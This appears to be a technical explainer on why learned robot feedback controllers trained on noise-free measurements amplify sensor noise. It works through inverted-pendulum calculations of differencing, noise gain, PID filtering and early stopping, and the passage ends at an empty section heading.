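# Sensitivity of learned feedback controllers to sensor noise absent from training

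## What a controller with only position sensors must learn

A feedback controller measures a physical system, computes a corrective action, applies it, and measures again, often many times a second. Cruise control and the software that keeps a walking robot upright both work this way. Engineers traditionally derive the rule that turns measurements into actions from a mathematical model of the machine. Over the past decade, many have instead trained neural networks to supply the rule. Engineers call this learned rule a policy.

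Every real sensor makes small errors, but a policy often trains entirely in a simulator with exact measurements or on recorded demonstrations that are also free of measurement error. It can then perform perfectly in simulation but respond violently on a real machine to errors that would otherwise be too small to matter. Its sensitivity to these errors depends largely on how it obtains speed, which many machines do not measure.

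### Why balance needs speed as well as position

A rod balanced on a motorised pivot, known as an inverted pendulum, is about the simplest machine that cannot do without feedback. For small angles its motion follows

angular acceleration = 9.8 × angle + action

where the angle is in radians from upright and the action is the angular acceleration that the motor adds. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (2025) uses the same pendulum, with a mass of 1 and a length of 1, as a test problem. The full equation there has the sine of the angle in place of the angle, a difference of less than one per cent for leans up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). With the motor off, the pendulum falls, and its lean soon doubles every 0.22 seconds.

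Suppose a designer who has both the angle and the angular speed chooses the rule

action = −25 × angle − 7 × angular speed

Putting this into the equation of motion gives an angular acceleration of −15.2 × angle − 7 × angular speed. The angle term now acts like a spring that pulls the pendulum upright. The speed term damps the motion, opposing it as friction would. Together they shrink a disturbance to about 3 per cent of its size within a second.

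Without the speed term, only the spring remains, and the pendulum swings from side to side with a period of 1.6 seconds and never settles. If a digital controller updates the action every 0.01 seconds and holds it constant in between, each push comes a little late, and the swing grows by a factor of 2.7 every 16 seconds. A more complex function of the angle, such as a neural network with a million weights, does not help, because any push that depends on position alone gives back on the inward swing exactly the energy that it took out on the outward swing.

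At a lean of 0.02 radians, the designer's rule calls for an action of −1.2 if the pendulum is falling outward at 0.1 radians per second. If the pendulum is already returning at that speed, the rule calls for +0.2, which gently brakes it. A controller that receives only the angle has the same input in both cases and must give the same output.

### Speed from an observation history

Many machines have good position sensors but no speed sensors. A robot may measure its joint angles directly but have to infer their velocities, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Designers sometimes discard a velocity signal. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a policy for robot hands that is not given joint velocities, because they are noisy or unavailable on the hardware, and has to recover them from its other inputs.

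The information has to come from the past. One angle measurement carries no information about speed, but two do: subtract the earlier from the later, divide by the time between them, and the result is the average speed over that time. This operation is differencing. If the sensor on the pendulum reports the angle every 0.01 seconds (the sampling interval, written h), then

angular speed ≈ (newest − previous) / 0.01 = 100 × newest − 100 × previous

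Substituting this estimate into the designer's rule gives −25 × newest − 700 × newest + 700 × previous, or

action = −725 × newest + 700 × previous

This is a complete policy for a pendulum with only an angle sensor. In the earlier example, the pendulum leans 0.02 radians and is falling outward at 0.1 radians per second, so the newest reading is 0.020 and the previous one is 0.019. The first term contributes −14.5 and the second +13.3, which add up to −1.2, the action the designer wanted. The speed estimate lags by about 5 milliseconds because it is an average over the last 10 milliseconds. This lag hardly matters because the pendulum takes a few tenths of a second to settle.

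No weight in the designer's rule was larger than 25 in magnitude, but the two-measurement version has weights of −725 and 700. These nearly cancel, leaving a net weight of −25 when the two readings agree. Useful actions are therefore small differences between large terms, and the terms grow as the sampling interval shrinks. This cancellation is harmless when the readings are exact, but it makes the controller sensitive to noise.

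A policy can use past measurements in two ways. The designer can feed the last H samples together into a network with no memory of its own, as in the pendulum policy above, where H = 2. Alternatively, the policy can be a recurrent network, which keeps a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, and updates them at each step from the newest measurement and their own previous values. A recurrent network with a single memory cell could reproduce the pendulum policy exactly by storing each reading for one step and multiplying it by 700 at the next. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, describe the standard account, in which such memory compresses the observation history into an estimate of the system's full state, which the sensors measure only partly. They argue that the memory needs to hold only the part of that estimate on which the best action depends.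 For the pendulum, that part is the single combination of angle and speed in the designer's rule.

The network can learn to take differences between position measurements without being designed to. Training rewards good control, which requires damping, so it favors networks that form some estimate of speed. The training process determines how the network forms that estimate. Two measurements leave little choice, while a longer window or a recurrent memory permits many different estimates.

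### Tasks that hide velocity

Researchers have used hidden velocities as a standard test of a policy's memory for about a decade. The usual cart-pole task, in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole, gives the policy the velocities. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes the version in the MuJoCo physics simulator, which supplies the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity at every step.

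In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained policies without velocity measurements. Their recurrent policies learned to swing a pendulum upright from its angle alone. In a cart-pole task, the policy also wasn't given the pole's length, which changed from episode to episode. A recurrent network solved this task every time and a memoryless one failed entirely, but the failure can't be attributed to the missing velocities alone because the length was also unknown.

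A year later, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) made the idea part of a public suite of 31 tasks. Five basic tasks, including cart-pole balancing, each had a "Limited Sensors" variation that reported positions and joint angles but no velocities. Sensor noise appeared in a separate variation, together with delayed actions. This separation let researchers study one difficulty at a time, but it also meant that a policy could learn to infer velocity from noise-free positions.

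Later work confirmed that networks learn to extract velocity from positions. In *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent policy on a pendulum task using only position readings and found that the values in its memory fell into groups that corresponded closely to the hidden angular velocity. On simulated robots, tasks with only positions proved easier than tasks with only velocities. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can get velocity by "one-step differentiation" of the positions, which is the rule with the weights of −725 and 700.

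Policies of this kind now control real robots. In *Fingers as Legs*, Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026) trained a detached robot hand to crawl on its fingertips. Fifty times a second, its non-recurrent network receives the last eight samples of 20 joint angles, along with the palm's orientation and rotation rate and the network's own earlier outputs, but no joint velocities. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a recurrent network for a robot hand that caps a bottle it is already holding. That policy also receives joint angles without velocities, 15 times a second, and in simulation it outperformed a network with an eight-sample window given the same amount of training data. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this use of history "a practical form of implicit state estimation".

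### How a policy learns, and why its sensors are often perfect

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. A program runs the policy, scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) used this method to train a network to balance a pole on a cart. The network earned one point for every 0.01-second step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright. Training ended when the network could do this for 1,950 steps (19.5 seconds). They trained it entirely in simulation, because repeating tens of thousands of trials on a physical rig is slow, expensive and hard on the equipment. They then connected the finished network to the real cart in their laboratory.

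A simulator of this sort computes the machine's state at each step by solving the equations of motion. The most direct way to give a policy its measurements is to pass on those computed values, as Xu and Tran did with all four positions and velocities. The measurements then contain no sensor noise unless someone adds it.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with an expert. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, the expert controls the machine, and a network learns to predict the expert's recorded actions from the sensor readings. The expert is often another program inside a simulator, with access to quantities that the finished policy will never receive. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (Niu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert the exact disturbance acting on a simulated system, while the student, the network that imitates it, gets only a history of measurements,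 including differences over 0.0001 seconds. Niu and colleagues stress that if one observation calls for two different expert actions, no deterministic student can reproduce both, however large its network. This happens with the pendulum at 0.02 radians if the student receives only the current angle. Trained equally often on outward and returning swings at 0.1 radians per second, the student would learn the average of the expert's two actions, −1.2 and +0.2, which is −0.5, the spring term without the friction term.

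Losing one velocity input can greatly reduce a policy's success even when it has many other inputs. Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SCDP*, trained networks to imitate a simulated expert at humanoid walking. With behaviour cloning, the simulated robot stayed on its feet in 70 per cent of trials with random disturbances when the network received the forward velocity of the pelvis, but in only 5 per cent when it did not, although it still received the velocities of the individual joints. Their method, which trains the network to predict the full motion of the body from sensor readings alone, raised success to over 99 per cent without the pelvis velocity. A history of four steps was enough. They then ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

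Random disturbances during training differ from sensor noise because they actually move the machine, and exact sensors measure that movement correctly. With a sensor error, the readings show movement that never took place. Xu and Tran's policy tried random variations of its actions during training. Carroll and colleagues recorded their expert under random pushes and with random errors in its actions, without which the student seldom kept its balance.

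Many developers add sensor noise during training. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which trains a humanoid to play tennis strokes, perturbs joint angles by up to 0.01 and joint velocities by up to 0.5. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025), a student policy learns from a teacher with errors of up to 0.01 in its history of joint positions. Noise-free training is therefore a common default but not universal, and a policy's sensitivity has to be judged in light of how it was trained.

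### Noise, offset and attack

Here, sensor noise means random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently at each sample. Two successive readings of a motionless pendulum therefore differ slightly, and differencing them gives a nonzero speed estimate.

A constant offset, or bias, is the same error in every reading, such as the error of an angle sensor mounted slightly crooked. Differencing removes it. If every reading is 0.001 radians too high, the two large terms of the pendulum policy still cancel, the action shifts by only 0.025, and the pendulum comes to rest about 0.0016 radians from upright, without shaking. In other tasks, an offset can do more damage than noise. Pei and colleagues trained their hand with random errors of 1 centimetre (one standard deviation) in the estimated positions of the objects. Performance stayed above 60 per cent when they raised that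 to 3 centimetres. With a large constant offset added, the syringe policy did worse than one with no information about the objects' positions. Tolerance of one kind of error is poor evidence of tolerance of the other, and developers often vary both in training, as Kazemipour and colleagues did with the offset of their hand's motion sensor.

An adversarial perturbation is an error chosen, within a size limit and with knowledge of the policy, to do as much harm as possible. For the pendulum policy, the worst perturbation of 0.001 radians per reading raises the newest reading and lowers the previous one. This changes the action by 1.425, which is 57 times the effect of a constant offset of the same size. Random noise will seldom produce this worst combination. But independent errors do not cancel as a constant offset does, so a policy that is barely affected by an offset may still shake badly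 when the sensor is noisy.

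## How differencing measurements amplifies noise

The two-measurement policy for the pendulum, action = −725 × newest + 700 × previous, balances it well when both readings are exact. With sensor noise of standard deviation σ, the variances of the two errors add, so the difference between the readings has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 × σ. Dividing by the sampling interval gives the error in the speed:

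standard deviation of speed error = (√2 / h) × σ

The factor √2/h is the noise gain of a two-sample difference. A noise gain is the standard deviation that sensor noise causes in an estimate or action, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

At h = 0.01 seconds, the noise gain is 141 per second. A fairly good angle sensor, with σ = 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees), therefore gives a typical speed error of 0.14 radians per second. This is larger than the pendulum's speed in the earlier example, where it was falling at 0.1 radians per second.

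The policy's two weights give a noise gain from sensor to action of √(725² + 700²), or about 1,008, so the same sensor puts an error of about 1.0 rad/s² into the action. The position term alone, −25 × angle, would contribute only 0.025, so nearly all of the error comes from the speed estimate. The error is almost as large as the action of −1.2 needed in the example. The motor command typically jumps by 1.7 from one update to the next.

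The pendulum hardly shakes, and its angle varies by only about a quarter of the sensor error. Each error enters the action with a weight of −725 and then, 0.01 seconds later, with a weight of +700, so the motor pushes one way and almost immediately pushes back. These rapid reversals heat and wear the motor, produce acoustic noise, and may require more torque than the motor can supply.

Sampling faster makes this worse. At h = 0.001 seconds the weights become −7,025 and +7,000, the noise gain rises to about 9,900, and the same sensor puts an error of 9.9 rad/s² into the action. In the linear model, gravity produces an acceleration that large only at a lean of a full radian. Shortening the lag from 5 milliseconds to 0.5 brings almost no benefit. The student network of Niu and colleagues has inputs that include differences over 0.0001 seconds, and if its measurements were noisy, those inputs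 would have a noise gain of about 14,000 per second. A 2026 experiment, described later, traced one learned controller's failure under noise to such a difference.

### The same policy, frequency by frequency

Any sequence of sensor errors is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and the policy amplifies the fast ones far more. The gain is 25 for a constant offset. The fastest oscillation that readings 0.01 seconds apart can represent changes sign at every reading, which makes 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). Opposite errors in successive readings are the worst case described earlier, with a gain of 1,425. Between these extremes, at frequency f,

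gain = √(25² + 4 × 725 × 700 × sin²(πfh))

which comes to 51 at 1 Hz and 441 at 10 Hz.

Independent noise is equally strong at every frequency up to 50 Hz, so the noise gain of 1,008 is the root-mean-square of this curve. More than 80 per cent of the variance that noise causes in the action comes from above 25 Hz, and less than 0.2 per cent from below 5 Hz. By contrast, most of the pendulum's motion as it recovers is at around 1 Hz or below.

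These figures describe the policy on its own. In operation, the policy's action moves the pendulum, and the sensor feeds that movement back to the policy. *Advances in PID Control*, a set of lecture slides by Åström, gives the exact response from noise to action in a linear loop as C/(1 + PC), where C is the controller's response and P is the machine's. At high frequency a heavy machine barely moves, so PC is close to zero and the response is close to C. For the pendulum, closing the loop changes the figure of 1,008 by a few per cent.

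### Less noise, more delay

Averaging should remove most of the noise, because nearly all of it lies at frequencies where the pendulum has no useful motion, but it also adds delay. One reading is not enough to distinguish noise from the start of a fall, so an estimator has to wait for more.

The simplest improvement on differencing fits a straight line through the last H readings by least squares and takes its slope as the speed. Each reading's weight is proportional to its distance in time from the middle of the window. The squared distances add up to h² × H(H² − 1)/12, which gives

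noise gain of the speed = √(12 / (H(H² − 1))) / h

For H = 2 this is again √2/h, or 141 per second. For H = 10 it is 11 per second. However, the slope estimates the speed at the middle of the window, so it lags the current speed by (H − 1)h/2 seconds, or 0.045 seconds for ten readings.

Delay also causes an error whenever the speed is changing. In the earlier example, gravity and the action together accelerate the pendulum at about 1 rad/s², so a speed estimate that is 0.045 seconds old is wrong by 0.045 rad/s, which makes the action wrong by 0.32 rad/s². The table compares this error with the noise in the action for σ = 0.001 radians and h = 0.01 seconds. The position term still uses the newest reading.

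| Readings in the line fit | Delay (s) | Noise gain of the action | Action error from noise (rad/s²) | Action error from delay (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 1,008 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 238 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 92 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 43 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

With six readings, the two errors are about equal, at 0.18. A longer window would work better for a pendulum that is nearly still, because the delay causes little error when acceleration is low, and a shorter one would work better for a pendulum recovering from a hard shove.

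Delay can also destabilise the loop because it reduces the phase margin, a stability margin defined in a later section. If the speed in the designer's rule arrived roughly 0.17 seconds late, the pendulum would keep swinging without settling.

Sampling faster now helps, as long as the window keeps the same length in time. Ninety-one readings at 0.001-second intervals span the same 0.09 seconds as ten readings at 0.01-second intervals, with the same delay but a noise gain of 4 per second instead of 11. The reduction in noise depends on each error being independent of the last. If the errors drift slowly compared with the sampling interval, extra readings mostly repeat the same error.

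A policy with a longer observation history can therefore reduce noise by accepting more delay. The network that drives Kazemipour and colleagues' crawling hand receives the last eight samples, taken at 50 per second. It could difference the newest two, with a noise gain of 71 per second and a delay of 0.01 seconds, or fit a line through all eight, with a noise gain of 7.7 per second and a delay of 0.07 seconds.

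### The smallest error that differencing can reach

Some sensor errors have a firm limit. For example, a digital encoder that divides a full turn into 4,096 steps is never wrong by more than half a step, or 0.0008 radians. When errors are limited this way, we can calculate exactly how far apart to take two readings.

Suppose that no reading is off by more than ε and that the acceleration never exceeds M. Take the difference between two readings separated by a time τ and divide by τ. In the worst case the two sensor errors have opposite signs, and they contribute 2ε/τ. The average speed over the interval also differs from the current speed, because the speed may have been changing throughout, and this contributes at most Mτ/2. So

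speed error ≤ 2ε/τ + Mτ/2

A short interval makes the first term large and a long interval the second. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives the best interval, τ = 2√(ε/M). The two terms are then equal, and the bound is

smallest worst-case error = 2√(εM)

With ε = 0.001 radians and M = 1 rad/s², the best interval is 0.063 seconds and the error is at most 0.063 rad/s. Differencing over 0.01 seconds allows an error of up to 0.205 rad/s. The smallest achievable bound is proportional to the square root of ε, so halving it requires a sensor four times as accurate.

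No estimator can lower this floor using the readings alone. If the pendulum starts at rest at −0.001 radians and accelerates at 1 rad/s² for 0.063 seconds, it reaches +0.001 radians moving at 0.063 rad/s. A sensor with errors of up to 0.001 radians could read exactly zero throughout this motion, and also throughout its mirror image, which ends at −0.063 rad/s. An estimator that receives only zeros must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.063 rad/s in at least one of them. This holds for a neural network with any number of weights and any length of memory.

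An estimator can do better if it uses information besides the readings. A policy that has access to its own past actions and has learned how the pendulum responds to them can predict most of the acceleration. M then needs to cover only the part it cannot predict, such as the effect of a gust of wind or an error in the model. If that part is at most 0.1 rad/s², the floor drops to 0.02 rad/s. The Kalman filter, described in a later section, improves on plain differencing in this way.

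### Derivative filters in PID control

Process engineers met this problem long before anyone trained networks to control machines. The most common industrial controller, the PID controller, adds three terms proportional to the control error, its accumulated total (the integral) and its rate of change (the derivative). The designer's rule for the pendulum is a PID rule without the integral term, with a proportional gain kp of 25 and a derivative gain kd of 7.

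In *Control Signal Constraints and Filter Order Selection for PI and PID Controllers*, Larsson and Hägglund (2011) observe that engineers often choose a PI controller, which has no derivative term, even where a derivative would improve control considerably. They give noise sensitivity as one reason. Leaving out the derivative can work for a plant that is stable by itself, but the pendulum would never settle without it.

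When engineers keep the derivative, they filter it. The standard commercial filter is first-order, and its time constant, Tf, sets a frequency below which the derivative works normally. Above that frequency, the derivative's gain levels off at kd/Tf instead of continuing to rise. Manufacturers often set Tf to a fixed fraction of the derivative time, kd/kp, which is 0.28 seconds for the pendulum. If Tf is one tenth of the derivative time, the gain of the continuous-time rule levels off at 275. This is well below 1,425, but it applies to all the noise at higher frequencies. A second-order filter on the whole measurement instead makes the gain fall towards zero at high frequencies.

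The order of the noise filter can determine whether a derivative term is useful. Larsson and Hägglund optimised controllers for several simulated processes to minimise the integrated absolute error (IAE), the total deviation that builds up after a sudden constant disturbance. They required the control action to vary no more than the sensor noise, and they also capped its changes from one sample to the next, because rapid fluctuations harm actuators more than large, slow movements do. For a process made of two simple lags, the best PI controller with a first-order filter had an IAE of 0.77. When the optimiser could add a derivative but still had only a first-order filter, it set the derivative to zero. With a second-order filter, it used the derivative, and the IAE fell to 0.55.

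They also computed a benchmark from almost unrestricted linear controllers with 1,000 adjustable coefficients, covering 20 seconds of signal. It scored 0.47, about 15 per cent better than the filtered PID controller. On a slower process with four lags, the advantage was 23 per cent. Under a strict noise limit, using a long signal history gave a moderate improvement over a well-filtered derivative, at least on linear, stable processes.

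### How engineers measure noise activity

Control engineers had long scored disturbance rejection with the IAE but had no equally standard score for noise. In *Measurement noise filtering for PID controllers*, Romero Segovia, Hägglund and Åström (2014) proposed two. The first, SDU, is the standard deviation of the control signal when the measurement noise is white (equally strong at all frequencies). The second, the noise gain kn, is the standard deviation of the control signal divided by that of the filtered measurement.

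Åström's slides give an approximate formula for kn. For a controller without an integral term it reduces to

kn ≈ √(kp² + 2kd²/Tf²)

For the pendulum, a second-order filter with Tf = 0.045 seconds delays slow signals as much as the ten-reading line fit does, and its kn is about 220. The denominator of kn is the noise left after filtering, which here is about a third of the sensor noise. Relative to the raw sensor noise, which is how noise gain is defined here, the gain is about 70. That is comparable to the line fit's 92, although the filter also delays the position term. Comparing published noise gains therefore requires checking which noise is in the denominator.

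Increasing the filter's time constant, Tf, reduces the noise in the action by a larger factor than it reduces kn, because it also reduces the noise in the denominator of kn. When the derivative dominates, SDU is proportional to kd/Tf^1.5, so halving Tf multiplies the noise in the action by about 2.8. A line fit follows nearly the same law when its window gets longer at a fixed sampling rate.

*Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*, an earlier extended abstract from the same group by Segovia, Häglund and Åström, used the largest gain from noise to action at any frequency, and the control bandwidth. The control bandwidth is the frequency at which that gain drops below a chosen small value. For the unfiltered pendulum policy, the largest gain is about 1,425, at 50 Hz. The largest gain is useful when the noise's frequencies are unknown, but SDU is a better indicator of wear when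 the noise is spread evenly across frequencies.

### What a filter costs

A filter delays a controller's response to real disturbances as well as to noise. Soltesz, Grimholt and Skogestad (2016), in *Simultaneous design of proportional–integral–derivative controller and measurement filter by optimisation*, measured this slowdown on a simulated process with a one-second lag and a one-second delay. An optimiser chose the PID gains and the filter together to minimise the IAE, subject to fixed limits on sensitivity to modelling errors and a ceiling on noise activity. Their measure of noise activity is proportional to the noise gain when the sampling interval is fixed.

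Without a limit on the noise measure, the optimiser chose almost no filter and the measure came to about 125. Soltesz and colleagues judged that this would cause unacceptable actuator wear in most industrial settings. Limiting the measure to 1, a more than hundredfold reduction, raised the IAE by only 7 per cent. Tighter limits of 0.32 and 0.1 raised it by 18 and 57 per cent respectively.

Between the loosest and the tightest limit, the optimiser slowed the filter, lowered the controller's overall gain by about a quarter and lengthened the derivative time. The usual practice of tuning the controller first and adding a filter afterwards misses the changes to gain and derivative time. This practice works when the filter acts only at frequencies well above those the controller needs. When the two ranges overlap, the filter also changes disturbance rejection and robustness.

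The Lund group offers a simpler procedure in a 2014 conference paper, also titled *Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*. An engineer sets Tf to a constant, α, divided by the loop's crossover frequency, which is roughly the highest frequency at which feedback still has much effect. The engineer then treats the filter as part of the process, retunes the controller, and repeats until the settings stop changing. The group derived shortcut formulas from this procedure by fitting results for 135 test processes. In their worked example, a stable process with one dominant lag, the recommended α of 0.05 raised the IAE by 7 to 19 per cent, depending on the tuning rule. In the earlier abstract, a heavier filter with an α of 0.2 made the IAE on the same process about 2.5 times as large for a PID controller and nearly 12 times as large for a PI controller.

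These performance losses do not carry over directly to the pendulum, because the test processes return to rest without control, while an unstable machine tolerates less delay. The rule also prescribes little filtering. The pendulum's crossover frequency is about 6.5 radians per second, so α = 0.05 gives a Tf of 0.008 seconds, which is less than one sampling interval and would leave most of the noise in place. Even so, adding a filter to a controller that has none can often remove most of its noise activity for a small loss of performance.

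### Observers and differentiators

The same tradeoff appears in nonlinear control theory with the high-gain observer, which Hassan Khalil did much to develop. The observer runs a small simulation of the machine alongside the real one and corrects the simulated position and speed in proportion to the difference between the simulated and measured positions. The correction gains increase as a design parameter, a short time constant, decreases. A shorter time constant reduces the error from unknown acceleration but increases the error from noise, just as a shorter τ does in differencing. With no model of the forces and suitable gains, the observer's speed estimate is identical to the derivative of a measurement that has passed through the second-order PID filter.

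Arie Levant's sliding-mode differentiator, from the 1990s, corrects its speed estimate at a fixed rate, with a sign that depends only on whether the measured position is above or below the estimated position. It corrects its position estimate at a rate proportional to the square root of the gap between the two, so small gaps get a proportionally stronger correction than in a linear observer. With continuous, exact measurements, the speed estimate reaches the true speed in finite time and stays there, provided that the gains are set for a valid bound M on the acceleration. Setting the gains requires M but not the noise level ε, whereas choosing the best τ for differencing requires both. With bounded noise, the differentiator's error is still proportional to √(εM), because it also cannot distinguish the two mirror-image motions that produce identical readings.

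## What training without sensor noise leaves undetermined

An engineer who filters a derivative has to decide how much sensor noise to accept in return for a faster response. Training on exact measurements leaves this tradeoff unsettled, because a policy's sensitivity to noise has no effect on its training score. That sensitivity then depends on incidental features of training, such as the smoothness of the recorded motion and the choice of algorithm.

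### Policies that agree on every exact reading

Suppose an expert controls the pendulum with the designer's rule, action = −25 × angle − 7 × angular speed. It knows the exact speed and updates the action every 0.01 seconds. A student learns to imitate it from angle readings alone. If nothing disturbs the pendulum, its angle and speed at one moment determine the rest of its motion, so two readings are enough to predict the third. Any three successive readings satisfy

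newest − 1.930 × previous + 0.931 × oldest = 0

Two readings are also enough to reproduce the expert's action exactly, with weights of about −700 and 675. These differ slightly from the simple difference's weights of −725 and 700 because they correct for its lag. A student with three readings can add any multiple of the zero combination above to its rule without changing its actions on these recordings. The table shows three of the infinitely many resulting policies.

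| Policy | Weight on newest | Weight on previous | Weight on oldest | Noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings only | −700 | 675 | 0 | 973 |
| Smallest possible noise gain | −342 | −16 | 334 | 478 |
| 1,000 × the zero combination subtracted | −1,700 | 2,605 | −931 | 3,247 |

When the pendulum leans 0.02 radians and is falling outward at 0.1 radians per second, all three produce an action of −1.2. In a noise-free simulation, they bring the pendulum upright along the same path. With the fairly good sensor of the previous section (σ = 0.001 radians), the noise in their actions is 0.97, 0.48 and 3.2 rad/s² respectively.

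A longer observation history leaves more freedom in the choice of weights. Ten readings satisfy eight independent relations of this kind, and the noise gain can be anything from 66 upwards. The policy with a noise gain of 66 has no weight larger than 34. Unlike the ten-reading line fit, it has no lag on these recordings, because it relies on the pendulum having followed the expert's rule throughout the window. After a sudden gust, its speed estimate is wrong until the older readings have left the window.

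Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that training also leaves the behavior of image classifiers partly undetermined. They split training images into patterns of different spatial frequency and deleted more than half of them, either the weakest or the finest. Networks trained on the remaining patterns classified the original test images almost as well as before. Ma and colleagues conclude that a network has to learn to use the relevant information correctly, but its use of the rest is "under-constrained" and can make it sensitive to perturbations. The zero combination in the pendulum's history corresponds to the irrelevant patterns in these images.

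### Accuracy on exact readings can favour noisy estimators

Training data usually include some disturbances, which break the exact relation between successive readings. The training loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the desired ones, then depends on how the policy estimates speed, but only through the estimate's accuracy on noise-free readings.

The next table compares four estimators at the state in the example above, as the pendulum recovers under the expert's rule. The second-order difference passes a parabola through three readings and takes its slope at the newest one, which removes the error from constant acceleration. The third-order difference does the same with a cubic through four readings. Dividing each weight and noise gain by h gives its value for a sampling interval of h.

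| Speed estimator | Weights, newest first | Error on exact readings (rad/s) | Noise gain | Error from noise at σ = 0.001 (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fit, three readings | (1, 0, −1)/2 | 0.010 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Difference, two readings | (1, −1) | 0.005 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Second-order difference, three readings | (3, −4, 1)/2 | 0.0002 | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| Third-order difference, four readings | (11, −18, 9, −2)/6 | 0.000006 | 3.84 | 0.38 |

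The two rankings are exact opposites. The third-order difference is about 1,700 times as accurate as the line fit on exact readings, but more than five times as noisy. Minimising a student's error on exact recordings would select the third-order difference over the other three, but a small amount of noise would change that selection. With σ above about 0.000024 radians, a fortieth of the error of the fairly good sensor, the two-reading difference has a smaller total error than the second-order difference.

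Engineers have long known about this conflict. Brown, Schneider and Mulligan (1992), in *Analysis of Algorithms for Velocity Estimation from Discrete Position Versus Time Data*, compared estimators for motors with position encoders, including the second- and third-order differences above. In simulations with changing speeds and unevenly spaced encoder lines, the higher-order differences followed changes in speed better, while least-squares fits filtered out measurement errors best. They concluded that the best choice depends on the application. Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A taxonomy of numerical differentiation methods*, also note that noise compromises many methods.

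Accuracy does not always require a high noise gain. One of the estimators that Brown and colleagues tested fits a parabola to eight readings by least squares. It has a noise gain of 0.56/h and an error of about 0.003 rad/s on exact readings in the pendulum example, both lower than those of the line fit and the two-reading difference. However, a loss computed from exact readings is still lower for the second-order difference, which is more accurate on those readings but over four times as noisy.

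The ranking on exact readings also depends on the motion being smooth over a few sampling intervals. If independent random gusts push the pendulum at every instant, its recent acceleration carries little information about its current acceleration, and extrapolating with a parabola or cubic no longer helps. The two-reading and second-order differences then have the same mean-square error on exact readings. The third-order difference has 1.5 times that error, and the three-reading line fit has twice that error. Noise-free training therefore favours high-order differences most strongly when disturbances change slowly compared with the sampling interval, which is more likely when sampling is fast.

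### Which policy gradient descent reaches

The lowest loss does not settle which policy training produces, because training usually stops before reaching it. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a linear policy and a squared loss, its progress has a simple formula. Split the error in the weights into separate patterns, or directions, such as the average of the readings and their differences. After t steps, the fraction of the error that remains in one direction is

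(1 − step size × variance of the readings in that direction)^t

The controller needs very many training steps to learn its weights along a direction in which the sensor readings hardly vary. If the readings do not vary in that direction at all, the weights along it keep their starting values.

Suppose the pendulum's angle typically varies by 0.02 radians in training and its speed by 0.08 radians per second, while slowly changing gusts add accelerations of about 0.6 rad/s². Three angle readings taken 0.01 seconds apart then vary mainly in their average. The variance is about 900 times smaller in the first-difference direction (newest minus oldest) than in the average, and nearly two million times smaller in the second-difference direction (newest − 2 × previous + oldest, with a slight adjustment for predictable acceleration). A direction counts as learned here when about 63 per cent of its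 error is gone. If the step size is just large enough to learn the average in one step, the first difference takes about 900 steps and the second difference nearly two million.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent first learns the spring term, then the damping, and much later a correction for the lag in the speed estimate. After 10,000 steps, it has learned the first difference almost completely but only about half a per cent of the second difference. The policy is then close to the one with weights of −342, −16 and 334 and a noise gain of 478. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the policy approaches the designer's rule with a second-order difference, which has weights of −1,075, 1,400 and −350 and a noise gain of 1,800. The additional training removes a typical action error of 0.044 rad/s² on exact readings, but with sensor noise of σ = 0.001 radians it raises the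 noise in the action from 0.48 to 1.8 rad/s².

Early stopping therefore keeps the noise gain down without an explicit penalty on it. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared gradient descent with ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. They treated gradient descent as a continuous process, where training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Stopping at time t gave an expected error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty coefficient of 1/t. A technical report by Bishop (1995), *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, had found close similarities between weight penalties, early stopping and training with noise.

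Longer training can lower a network's prediction error but make it a worse controller, even for reasons unrelated to sensor noise. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, Pagadala (2026) trained networks to predict the firing rate of simulated neurons from a short history and used the predictions to choose a light stimulus. Extending the training from at most 900 passes through the data to at most 10,000 lowered the prediction error from about 1.6–1.85 to 1.4 spikes per second, but tracking got worse in most conditions. It got worse because the longer-trained networks adapted less well to an unknown sensitivity of the neurons to light, not because of sensor noise. The experiment is therefore analogous to the sensor-noise problem but is not evidence about noise gain.

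### Rescaled inputs and adaptive optimisers

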